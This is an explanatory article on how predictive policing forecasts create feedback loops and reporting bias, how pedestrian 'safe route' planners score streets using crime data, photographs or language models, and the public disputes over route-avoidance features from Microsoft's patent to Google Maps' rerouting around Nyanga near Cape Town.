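PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime or use arrest data. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the records had included reports that led to no arrest, and that the two researchers had chosen drugs because an independent survey existed. Another objection was that the estimates placed drug users at home, where people don't always use drugs. Lum answered that most use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession.

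These replies support the claim that police records distort the picture of drug crime. They are less convincing on burglary, where most reports come from victims. Oakland is closer to a worst case, in which the police find most incidents themselves.

### How a small difference runs away

Ensign and colleagues used an urn model from probability theory to work out why such a feedback loop occurs. The urn holds red balls for past incidents in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day a dispatcher draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the dispatcher adds another ball of the same color.

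Let x be A's share of the balls, and so its chance of getting the patrol. Let a and b be the chances that an officer finds a crime on a visit to A or to B. A new incident comes from A with probability x × a and from B with probability (1 − x) × b. A's expected share of new incidents is therefore

x × a / (x × a + (1 − x) × b)

The correct share would be a / (a + b). The two differ because officers find crime only where they go.

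If the districts have equal crime rates, a and b cancel, which leaves x, so new incidents reproduce the existing split. Suppose A starts with 60 recorded incidents and B with 40. A will supply about 60% of new ones, and nothing pulls its share toward the correct 50%. Chance moves the share around at first, but each new ball matters less as the urn fills up, so the share settles. Ensign and colleagues apply a theorem under which the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40, A's final share averages 60% and usually lands between 50% and 70%. If each district starts with one incident, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

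The result is more extreme when the rates differ even slightly. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, all patrols eventually go to B. The table shows a simplified version in which police make 1,000 visits a year and divide them according to the previous year's incidents.

| Year | Visits to A | Visits to B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
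| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 27.8 | 79.4 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 0.8 | 109.1 |

B has 52.4% of the crime, so the split of visits in year 2 is exactly right. But B's higher crime rate has already led to extra visits, and the police then count it again, so the ratio of visits grows by another 10% every year. The drift is slower in the urn model because old incidents stay in the data, but the eventual result is the same.

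Reports from residents reduce the error, since people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the incidents that officers find, B's share in this example settles at about 53.6%, little more than a percentage point too high. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that reports don't remove the error entirely. Still, this loop should distort a forecast of burglaries much less than a forecast of drug offences.

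Their correction discounts incidents that officers found because a forecast had sent them to the area. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but district A gets 900 visits and district B gets 100. At one crime per 10 visits, officers find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The police then discard each incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. On average, this removes 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, leaving 9 from each. In the table, the same rule would hold B at 52.4% every year. Dividing each district's incidents by its visits also works.

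Residents' reports should keep their full weight, so the police need to know how they learned of each incident. But they may not have that information. The Markup found that crime reports from Plainfield, New Jersey, did not record whether an officer on patrol or a member of the public had reported the incident.

In simulations with Oakland's drug data, Ensign and colleagues compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the uncorrected urn model sent every patrol there. The results from PredPol's own algorithm varied widely between runs, and with the correction they fluctuated around the right share. The simulations assume that officers and residents reveal crime at its true rate in each area, and the correction may fail if they don't. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent burglaries, sending more officers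 to an area will lower its recorded burglaries, which weakens the feedback loop or even reverses it.

### What the Los Angeles trial could and could not show

A randomized trial tested predictive policing on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported how this trial and a second one in Kent, England, affected crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) then examined the arrests from the Los Angeles trial.

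Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst separately chose twenty 500-by-500-foot cells in each division. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without being told whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles, and used crime reports rather than arrests.

The racial make-up of arrests hardly differed between the two kinds of day. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of those arrested on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Total arrests across each division did not change significantly. Inside the chosen cells, however, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days (the North Hollywood figures adjust for an unequal number of days):

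| Division | Arrests in analyst's cells | Arrests in algorithm's cells | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's cells also had two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime stayed level or fell. Brantingham and colleagues take this as evidence that the algorithm found places with more crime rather than making officers quicker to arrest people there. Inside the Southwest cells, the Black share of arrests rose from 70% to 76%. The difference across all three divisions could easily be due to chance, but the trial had too few arrests to reliably detect a real increase of that size.

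The random assignment makes this a fair comparison between software and human analysts. But the analysts also worked from what the police already knew, and if both maps had the same bias, the trial would have shown no difference. Every division got 20 cells a day whichever map it used, so the software could not move patrols from one division to another. Days using the software's map also alternated with days using the analysts' map within the same divisions, so a feedback loop that built up over months would have affected both maps.

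Arrests are also only a small part of policing, since about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public end in one. The trial has no data on stops and searches, and it cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as the published article discloses.

The trial's result is compatible with the Oakland simulation because the Los Angeles software used reports of property crime, which depend much less on patrols than drug arrests do. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts rely on arrests or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

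The benefits were also uncertain. At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction in crime, but in a Pittsburgh trial, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Officers in Pittsburgh made only 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols.

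### Victims' reports can mislead too

Using only victims' reports instead of arrest data does not fully solve the problem, because victims in some districts are more likely to report crimes than victims in others. Akpinar and colleagues tested this approach with a survey from Bogotá, Colombia, which asked about 10,000 people whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

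Usaquén had the highest victimization rate, 18%, but the lowest reporting rate, 13%, which works out to about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Antonio Nariño, 15% of residents were victims and 33% of them reported it, or about 5 reports per 100 residents. Police records would therefore make Usaquén look less than half as dangerous as Antonio Nariño, although a larger share of its residents were victims.

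The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates. They trained one self-exciting model on every crime and another only on reported crimes. Each model then picked the 50 worst cells every day from a grid of one-kilometer squares. The model with complete data chose about the right number of cells in every district. The model trained on reported crimes found only about a fifth as many hot spots in Usaquén as there really were, and 26% too many in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be picked. A simple moving average had a similar bias.

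Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate to correct for unreported crime brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the software often picked the wrong cells. The adjustment scales every cell's forecast in a district by the same factor, so it cannot show which streets had the unreported crimes. To find those streets, the city would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

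The Bogotá crimes were simulated, and the city's reporting rates are lower than those in the United States. But the mechanism works wherever reporting rates differ between places, even if the police are not prejudiced. Residents of districts that under-report crime lose protection, while districts that report a lot get more patrols than their crime justifies. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tries to detect the problem without a victim survey. It compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and flags the outliers. Auditors can use the flags to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

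### How often were the forecasts right?

In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analyzed PredPol's forecasts for 38 US jurisdictions and found that they disproportionately predicted crime in low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods. Without an independent measure of crime, nobody could tell how much of this pattern reflected real differences in crime, but the reporters could check whether the forecasts came true.

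Forecasts are hard to test where police follow them, because a quiet street might mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol scared off a burglar. Plainfield offered a cleaner test. Its officials said that they had never used the software to direct patrols and that officers' visits to 129 of the 23,760 forecast locations were coincidental. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) excludes those visited locations and compares the other 23,631 forecasts, made between February and December 2018, with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

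These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It issued 80 forecasts a day in a city that had only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if it had correctly forecast each of them once, its success rate would have been about 1.4%. It anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which is a more informative figure. These included 20 of 139 robberies and aggravated assaults and 8 of 116 burglaries. The Markup made the test slightly generous by drawing cells 600 feet wide instead of 500, but it could not count unreported crimes.

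A 10% catch rate is useful only if officers could not have done as well without the software. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which gave up PredPol, wrote that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar forecasts. None of the 37 other departments could point to an arrest that resulted directly from a PredPol forecast.

A crime map can guide responses other than police patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis of crime and land use showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organization used the data to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

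### Crime mapping and the law in 2026

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, an early customer, banned predictive policing that year. Plainfield dropped the software too. In 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year, and its customers moved to a patrol-planning product from SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the forecasting code. It had acquired HunchLab, a competing forecasting tool, in 2018.

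Support for crime forecasting has continued after the product ended. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review from a US think tank, presents careful, transparent forecasting as a natural extension of sending patrols to known hot spots, a practice with strong evidence behind it. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, November 2026) describes another use of maps, though directing officers to an emergency does not require forecasting crime. Some US agencies are looking at individuals instead of places. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* summarizes 404 Media's reporting that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial records and tell local police which drivers to stop.

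Britain has the most ambitious public plan. In August 2025, *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, the official announcement, committed an initial £4 million to an interactive map of England and Wales. The map, due by 2030, would forecast where knife crime is likely to happen and show early signs of anti-social behavior. A second phase began in April 2026 as part of a £50 million program that also covers other research. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes a street-level map of knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behavior. Local pilots are meant to cut the crimes they target by 30%, starting with knife crime.

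The British plan partly combines forecasts about places with data about people. Police, councils and social services are to share data that includes criminal records and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, published by UKRI, the public body that funds the research, lists analysis of offender networks among the first projects. When the plan was announced, the chief executive of St Giles, a charity that works on knife crime, warned that some communities risked being unfairly profiled.

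European Union law distinguishes more sharply between predictions about people and predictions about places. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban covers risk assessments of individuals, so it generally doesn't apply to a forecast that ranks streets without naming anyone, or to a navigation app that uses the same police records to steer pedestrians around a district.

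## How does a route planner compute a "safe" route?

Researchers have been building apps that use police records to direct pedestrians since the early 2010s. Once every street has a score, finding the route with the lowest total is routine for a computer. The planners differ in where they get a street's risk figure and in how long a detour they allow to avoid that risk, and these choices determine which places lose pedestrians.

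### Trading distance against recorded crime

Galbrun, Pelechrinis and Terzi, in *Safe Navigation in Urban Environments*, built the planner that *SafeRoute* calls SafePath. They took a year of police incident reports from Chicago and Philadelphia, ending in September 2013, and spread each incident over the surrounding area with a bell-shaped curve, so a street's risk score depends on how many incidents happened nearby and how close they were. The scores rank streets by risk but do not give a walker's actual chance of being robbed.

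The three researchers did not want to add distance and risk together with a fixed weight, because meters and probabilities have no common unit and users differ in how far they will walk to be safer. Their planner offers a short list of routes instead. It drops any route if another is at least as good on both distance and risk and better on one. For a walk home from the Philadelphia Museum of Art, it offered five:

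| Route | Length (meters) | Risk (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,955 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 4,027 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4,922 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 5,988 | 1.70 |

Route 2 adds 72 meters and cuts the risk by 13%. Going from Route 4 to Route 5 adds more than a kilometer but cuts the risk by less than 1%, so an app that showed only the safest route would waste much of the walker's time.

To find the routes in between, the planner starts with the shortest and the safest and works out the exchange rate at which they tie. Route 5 saves 0.62 units of risk for 2.033 extra kilometers, so a kilometer is worth about 0.305 units. The planner then runs an ordinary search with this cost:

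cost = risk + 0.305 × kilometers

Routes 1 and 5 both total about 3.53, but Route 4 totals only 3.21, so the planner adds it to the list. The planner then repeats the step between Routes 1 and 4, with a kilometer worth 0.63 units, and finds Route 2. It stops when a search finds no new route.

Galbrun and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 pairs of starting points and destinations in each city. Some complete lists had more than 100 routes, too many for a pedestrian to compare. Stopping the search early gave at most eight routes, took about a quarter of the time and still covered most of the range of trade-offs. This was their main result, and it is about computing rather than crime. The journal version, *Urban navigation beyond shortest route*, was published in 2016.

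### Learning from crime points and from visits

SafeRoute argues that a smoothed crime map hides small clusters of crime. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts toward those that earn the most reward. At each intersection, the program chose a compass direction. It first learned to copy shortest routes, then trained on a reward for safety. For each street on a route, it looked up the shootings, assaults and robberies listed on the website SpotCrime within a radius equal to the street's length. The reward was the average distance to those crimes, divided by the length of the route.

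The tests covered short walks in downtown Boston, New York and San Francisco. SafeRoute's paths stayed up to 17% farther from nearby crimes than SafePath's safest ones. The average gain was 7.3% on the shorter walks and 8.8% on the longer ones, but on longer walks in San Francisco SafeRoute did 6.6% worse. In one set of New York results, the average distance from past crimes rose from 0.098 to 0.118 miles, an increase of about 32 meters.

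The test used almost the same measure as the reward, so it shows that the program learned its task, but not that the task was the right one. Average distance is an odd measure of danger. Suppose one robbery took place 40 meters from the middle of a 100-meter street. If nine more happen 90 meters from that point, the average distance rises from 40 meters to 85, and the reward for the street is larger with ten robberies nearby than with one.

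*A Crowd-enabled Solution for Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Safe Route Planning* (Islam, Hashem and Shahriyar, 2021) describes a planner that uses travelers' own experiences, since many incidents never reach the police and many women do not want to share details of harassment with a company. Each user's phone keeps a score from −10 to 10 for every map cell the user has visited. Safe visits raise the score, bad ones lower it, and all scores fade with time. To plan a route, a phone requests scores from other users' phones and averages them. It then ranks routes by their worst cell, so a short stretch in a bad cell can give an otherwise good route a low rank. It considers only routes up to a set length, by default 1.2 times that of the shortest route.

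The planner found a route in about half a second, and a more private version revealed 47% fewer scores. In tests for Chicago, Philadelphia and Beijing, the shortest route was also the safest only 2.7% of the time.

The researchers designed the planner to avoid the gaps in police records, but they tested it on data simulated largely from those records. No user had reported a safe or unsafe visit. The researchers inferred visits from Foursquare check-ins in the American cities and from the location traces of 87 people in Beijing. They then assigned crimes to visits at random, more often in cells with more recorded crime. For Beijing they had only the centers of crime hotspots, so they generated crimes around those centers using the pattern in Chicago.

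### Language models and street photographs

Designs from 2025 and 2026 mostly change where the risk figure comes from. *DangerMaps* (Oppenlaender, 2025) used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rate 75-meter squares of a map from 0 (unsafe) to 100 (safe) for a traveler of a given age and gender, alone or in a group. The prompt included government travel advice, Wikipedia pages on crime, data from the crowdsourced site Numbeo and a list of nearby features such as street lights and shops. Most of this information describes a whole country or city, so differences between neighboring squares must come mainly from the nearby features and from what the model associates with the street and neighborhood names.

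At first the model used only part of the scale, so Oppenlaender reworded the prompt until the ratings spread out. A rating of 30 therefore does not correspond to any number of incidents or trips. The prototype only colors a map, though a developer could use its ratings in a route planner. Oppenlaender had recruited local people for a study to check the ratings but had not yet run it. In discussing ethics, Oppenlaender treats a false alarm as harmless to the traveler, apart from a missed experience, and does not consider the café that loses a customer. Oppenlaender does acknowledge that crowdsourced data may perpetuate stereotypes.

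Parkinson and colleagues' walking planner for Manchester and Huddersfield uses street photographs to score how safe each street looks, instead of using police-recorded crime. On walks of 3 to 6 kilometers in Manchester, the median detour was 2.7%, and the median gain in the length of low-risk street was 12.8%. On walks under a kilometer, the median route did not change. Only 1.8% of Manchester's network was rated high-risk, so the planner rarely steered anyone away from a high-risk street and mostly replaced neutral streets with low-risk ones.

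They also compared the scores with 3,669 ratings that participants in Huddersfield gave to 494 of the images. The correlation between the ratings and the planner's classes was 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because participants disagreed with each other, no model could be expected to exceed about 0.74. A second version did 44% better on the images used for development, but its correlation with the participants' ratings was no better, at 0.25. A planner can therefore improve on its benchmark without getting any closer to local people's judgments.

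Other recent designs put more weight on the walker's situation. *Safest paths for women at night in Cluj Napoca* (2025) describes a Romanian app that favors lit and crowded streets, on the grounds that women feel less alone there. Students tried the app, and the paper concludes that its routes are safer because they are brighter and busier, but those are the same criteria the app uses to choose them. *When Shortest Isn't Safest* (2026) proposes a planner for older pedestrians that would show several routes with their trade-offs and account for whether they are walking alone.

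### Did anyone end up safer?

In the three planners that rely on crime data, a "safer" route is farther from recorded crime or has less of it along the way. Neither these three studies nor those by Parkinson and Oppenlaender measured whether people who followed the advice became victims less often, or what happened in the places people avoided.

Attacks are so rare that such a test would need a very large number of walks. Suppose ordinary routes carry a risk of 20 incidents per million walks and a safety planner halves it. A trial with 100,000 walks on each kind of route would produce, on average, two incidents on the ordinary routes and one on the safer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the improvement reliably would take more than two million walks on each. Only a company with a large user base could collect that many, and it would also need to find out who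 had been attacked.

Parkinson and colleagues warn that diverting pedestrians from a low-scoring street might make it more dangerous for those who still use it, because fewer people are around to notice trouble. They note that a study done at one moment, like theirs, cannot detect this effect.

### Why counting incidents can pick the wrong street

A planner that counts incidents without dividing by exposure can favor the riskier street, as in the underpass example. Suppose it has to choose between these two:

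| | Busy street | Quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 40 | 4 |
| Passers-by a year | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents per million passers-by | 20 | 80 |

The busy street has ten times as many incidents as the quiet one, but the quiet one is four times as dangerous per person. If the planner moves 10,000 walks from the busy street to the quiet one and the rates stay the same, the expected number of incidents on those walks rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Shops on the busy street also lose customers because of an incident count that mostly reflects how many people go there.

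Galbrun and colleagues' risk figures have this problem because they divide by the city's total crime rather than by the number of people on each street. SafeRoute does not adjust for foot traffic either. Road engineers are more used to making this kind of adjustment. Xu and colleagues note that crash-based safety standards divide the number of crashes by a measure of exposure, such as population.

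The design by Islam and colleagues comes closest to using a rate, because safe visits count in a place's favor. Two bad visits out of ten lower a place's score less than two out of two. But their simulation based the chance of an incident on each visit on the cell's crime count, without adjusting for how many people go there, so the test data reintroduced the error. The app in Cluj-Napoca would choose correctly between the two streets without any crime data, because it favors crowded streets.

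### How thresholds and averages cut places off

Accurate risk figures can still lead to exclusion if the planner uses a hard risk limit. In a second version of their planner, Galbrun and colleagues judge a route by its most dangerous street. The planner deletes every street above the limit and finds the shortest route through the rest. It keeps the limit high enough that the start and destination stay connected, so it always returns a route.

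That guarantee no longer holds if a company fixes the limit in advance. Suppose the limit is 5, and a neighborhood has 200 streets with a risk of 2 each. The only ways in are six streets with a risk of 5.1. The planner deletes those six, which makes all 200 safe streets unreachable. With a limit of 5.2, it would have kept all of these streets.

A threshold also hides differences between roads on the same side of it. Xu and colleagues drew the line between high-risk and safe roads at three stars because the World Bank and other agencies require three stars for road construction projects. But a planner using their two classes would treat one-star and two-star roads the same.

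Averaging incidents over large zones can penalize safe streets. Take two zones of 20 streets each, with equal foot traffic on every street. In the first, two streets each have 41 incidents a year and the other 18 each have one, for an average of 5. In the second, every street has 4. A planner that uses zone averages will send people around the first zone, although 18 of its streets are safer than any street in the second. Someone who has to enter the first zone will get no warning about the two streets that account for 82 of its 100 incidents.

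Real planners lose detail the same way. SafePath did so by smoothing its crime map. Parkinson and colleagues tried replacing each image's risk class with an average weighted by the model's confidence. This gave most streets nearly the same score, and the planner no longer measurably changed the median route.

### Avoiding a place because little is known about it

Scoring each street separately avoids this problem but leaves fewer observations per score. A cautious designer might then use the highest risk that the data can reasonably support. This is often the top of a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of cases.

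Suppose a planner avoids any street where the upper end of the interval is above 50 incidents per million walks. The busy street from the earlier example and a side street might both have a true risk of 20 per million. The intervals below treat incidents as independent chance events.

| Data | Walks | Incidents | Estimated rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street, one year | 2,000,000 | 40 | 20 | 14 to 27 |
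| Side street, one year | 50,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |
| Side street, one year after 90% of walkers leave | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 738 |
| Side street, ten years with no avoidance | 500,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 to 37 |

The streets in the first two rows have the same estimated rate and differ only in the amount of data, but the planner allows the busy street and avoids the side street.

If 90% of walkers follow the planner's advice, the side street gets 5,000 walks the next year. At the street's true rate, there is a 90% chance that none of them ends in an incident. Yet a planner that uses only the latest year would put the worst case at 738 per million, because 5,000 safe walks are weak evidence about a rare event. Including the first year's data would lower the figure only to about 101. If people had kept using the street, ten years of data would probably have brought the worst case under the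 limit.

A planner that only counted incidents would make the opposite mistake. It would count zero incidents on the side street, rank it as perfectly safe and route everyone back to it.

The planner that Islam and colleagues designed includes a version of this loop. It leaves out any street in a cell that no user has visited within a set number of days. A cell with a bad score can therefore drop out of the network if users stay away for long enough. People who go there for other reasons can keep it in the network, but only if they use the app.

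Streets without data are less likely to stay that way when the data comes from a source other than the users' own trips. Parkinson and colleagues use photographs from Google Street View, so a street can get a score even if none of the planner's users ever walks down it. They penalize streets without photographs, and this penalty applied to 14.3% of the Manchester network, but removing it hardly changed their results. The median gain in low-risk street on long walks fell from 12.8% to 12.0%.

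## Why have route-avoidance features been disputed?

The planners described so far were mostly research projects, and few people outside the field argued about them. The public disputes began when a large company patented a similar idea and critics objected that such tools would mark Black and poor neighborhoods as places to avoid. The opposite complaint arose in Cape Town, where robbers attacked visitors on a road that a navigation app had recommended, and two of the victims sued Google for not routing them around it.

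### Microsoft's walking directions

Microsoft applied for a US patent on walking directions in December 2007 and received it on January 3, 2012. In the patent, *Pedestrian route production*, Tashev, Couckuyt and colleagues (2012) argue that pedestrians need their own route planner because they are more exposed than drivers to cold weather, rough ground and unsafe neighborhoods.

One example is a man who walks home from his office on weekdays. The software learns his usual walk, finds in his schedule that his daughter has a recital in a few hours, and infers that he wants a quick route. It also keeps him relatively safe, for instance by "taking the user through neighborhoods with violent crime statistics below a certain threshold."

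The inventors do not explain how to set that threshold, how large a neighborhood is, or whether to divide the number of crimes by the number of people on the street. These details determine which places a planner cuts off, as the examples of hard limits and zone averages showed. *Pedestrian route production* also lists "demographic information" among the data the software might collect, but does not explain its purpose, so the term could mean the walker's age or the residents' race.

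A patent's legal reach depends on its numbered claims rather than on the examples in its description. Microsoft's application, published in 2009 as *Pedestrian Route Production*, has three independent claims, none of which mentions crime or demographics. The first covers any system that obtains information about pedestrian travel and uses it to produce directions. Microsoft was trying to protect a broad idea, and avoiding crime was one use of it.

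The software could also learn whether a user has cared about safe neighborhoods in the past and adapt directions for someone who tends to avoid particular areas. If a user avoids Black neighborhoods out of prejudice, the software might treat that habit as a preference and keep following it, whatever the crime figures show. The inventors also expected businesses to pay for customers. For example, a coffee shop might pay the company running the planner to add it to a route. If foot traffic is worth paying for, a shop in a neighborhood above the threshold loses something of value when the planner sends walkers elsewhere.

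The idea of routing people around crime predates the patent, which cites a 2005 filing on "safety-optimized" navigation and a 2006 Volvo filing on reducing the risk of crime to overland transport. A similar application, *Safe route configuration*, proposed weighing the likelihood of accidents and crime rates along a path. It describes this as a break with "market trends and conventional wisdom", because most route planners were built for drivers, who are relatively protected.

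WBAA, a public radio station in Indiana, reported that many headlines called Microsoft's invention the "avoid ghetto" feature, although the word "ghetto" appears nowhere in the patent. Some people called the feature racist, while others saw it as the next step in satellite navigation.

Sarah Chinn, who wrote a book on technology and American racism, understood why people might want such a feature to feel safe, but thought it would reinforce false assumptions about violent crime (Chang, 2012, *The "Avoid Ghetto" Walking App*). She said that much of American culture assumes that being a criminal goes with being poor and not white.

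Her objection would apply even to a planner with accurate data. A walker who follows a detour sees only that the app avoided a district and may assume a reason based on stereotypes. But the critics were judging a proposed design with no threshold, map or users, so nobody could measure which neighborhoods it would have avoided or whether it would have protected anyone.

### Ghetto Tracker and SketchFactor

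Two later projects relied on users' opinions. The homepage of Ghetto Tracker, a website that attracted attention in September 2013, asked locals to rate which parts of town were safe and which were "ghetto, or unsafe", as quoted in Digital Trends' *This unintentionally racist app wants to show you where the nicer side*. This wording equated "ghetto" with "unsafe", so users could give a neighborhood a bad rating without knowing of any crime there.

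Critical coverage began on September 3. The founder renamed the site "Good Part of Town", removed the word "ghetto" and put up a stock photograph of a more racially diverse family, according to WTKR (2013). The rating system's purpose did not change, and critics still complained that the site ignored deeper issues of race and class. The Root's *Racist Sites Deleted* reported that the founder then took the site down and left a message that it was "not worth the trouble". The site was back within days.

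The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, argued that other apps did much the same thing as Ghetto Tracker in less blatant and arguably more pernicious ways. It named Microsoft's patent and Waze, a navigation app that Google had recently bought. The comparison is unfair to Waze as a whole, since it mostly reports traffic. But route avoidance is harder to notice and object to than Ghetto Tracker's public ratings, because a driver who follows turn-by-turn directions may never learn that the app has avoided a place.

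SketchFactor, an iPhone app released in August 2014, let users report specific experiences, including harassment, racial prejudice and general weirdness, and gave places a "sketch factor" from 1 to 5. Washingtonian's *New Smartphone App Is Designed to Help You Avoid “Sketchy” Neighborhoods* (2014) noted that most of the Washington neighborhoods the app had marked were among the city's more diverse. Vice objected that "sketchiness" was vague enough to disguise racist stereotypes.

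Co-founder Allison McGuire replied that racial profiling is itself "sketchy" and that people could use the app to report racism against them, according to Raw Story's *White duo behind app to avoid 'sketchy' neighborhoods is shocked to hear* (2014). In Hot Air's *Smartphone app to help you avoid dangerous areas is obviously racist* (2014), a defender pointed to ordinary uses, such as choosing a hotel while traveling or avoiding dimly lit streets.

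McGuire's reply has some merit, because a Black user followed around a shop in a rich district could report it and make the district look worse. But a single score combines that report with reports of assaults and of strangers who looked odd. Opening the app to everyone also doesn't give residents an equal voice. Suppose 90 visitors give a district a 4, where higher means sketchier, and 10 residents give it a 2. The average is 3.8, so the residents, who know the district best, have lowered its score by only 0.2.

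SketchFactor did not last. McGuire went on to launch Walc, a walking app that gave directions by landmarks instead of rating neighborhoods.

### Nyanga and the road to the airport

Nyanga, a township on the Cape Flats plain near Cape Town's international airport, has a severe problem with violence. SAnews' *Nyanga tops murder stats* (2018) reported that its police station recorded 308 murders in the latest annual figures, the most of any station in the country and 9.6% more than the year before. Murder records depend little on where police patrol, so these figures are hard to attribute to biased policing.

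In 2023, attackers injured or killed several people driving to or from the airport:

- **March:** A rock broke the window of Leonie van der Westhuizen's car and hit her on the head. She went into cardiac arrest and died. Google Maps had reportedly sent the family through Nyanga because their planned route was closed.
- **July:** A rock fractured the jaw of Lucilla Vlok, a 21-year-old student, on the N2, the main highway to the airport.
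- **August:** Gunmen killed Kar Hao Teoh, a British surgeon, in the Nyanga area.
- **October:** Robbers broke Jason Zoladz's jaw with a brick and held up him and his wife Katharine at gunpoint. They were following Google Maps to the airport.
- **November 3:** Robbers shot Walter Fischel, a 55-year-old American, in the face soon after he left the airport. His navigation app had reportedly shown the way through Nyanga as the most direct.

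The apps' role in these attacks varies. Vlok was on the highway, which drivers would use to avoid Nyanga. Tshuma's *Google Maps and Waze to stop suggesting notorious Nyanga, Borcherds Quarry routes* (2023) says that Teoh took a wrong turn, and DW's *South Africa turns to Google in bid to curb crime* (2023) says that he was avoiding road closures. Neither reports that an app sent him there. However, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Maps and Waze Alter Routes After Tourists Harmed in South Africa* (2023), an entry in a log of AI incidents, attributes a death to the apps' directions without naming the victim.

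Ten days after the attack on Fischel, Google South Africa's director, Alistair Mokoena, said that Google and Waze had classed some routes as "high-risk routes or crime hot spots" and would stop recommending them. He was speaking at a ceremony in Parliament, where Google was signing a tourism agreement with the government. He said the company would take guidance from the authorities, including the City of Cape Town, which was also putting up warning signs.

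Mokoena later told DW that the authorities had asked Google to drop one part of the route. Mokoena also said that police had counted about 58 crime hotspots across the country and that Google could remove a place only after an official request.

The reports differ on when the change took effect and how much of the map it covered. In *Google Maps will no longer direct visitors through Cape Town township* (Marks, 2023), Mokoena said it had not yet gone live, but Tourism Update's *Google Maps addresses crime hotspots after tourist attack* reported that Google had already activated it. Marks describes Nyanga and some airport routes as excluded, while Mokoena's account to DW suggests a single stretch of road. Banning through traffic on one road would affect residents far less than banning it across the township.

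The change also applied only to car routes, so it did not protect tourists who took the bus. Travel News' *Google Maps reroutes users to safety* found that for a trip from the airport to the suburb of Blouberg, the public transport option still sent travelers to a bus interchange on Spine Road, which officials and locals considered unsafe because of crashes and crime.

### How dangerous was the route?

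The murder figures do not measure the risk per trip to a driver passing through. None of the reports gives the number of trips, though Google would have been well placed to estimate it from its own users' data.

Many people who travel to and from Nyanga are not tourists. GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) reports that about 230 minibus taxis carry more than 16,000 people to and from the township every day, and that about 150 traders work at the taxi rank. Their risk may be quite different from a tourist's, because robbers looking for luggage and foreign passports have reason to target rental cars. A route could therefore be dangerous for visitors but ordinary for commuters. A safety judgment limited to visitors would fit the evidence better than one applied to the whole township.

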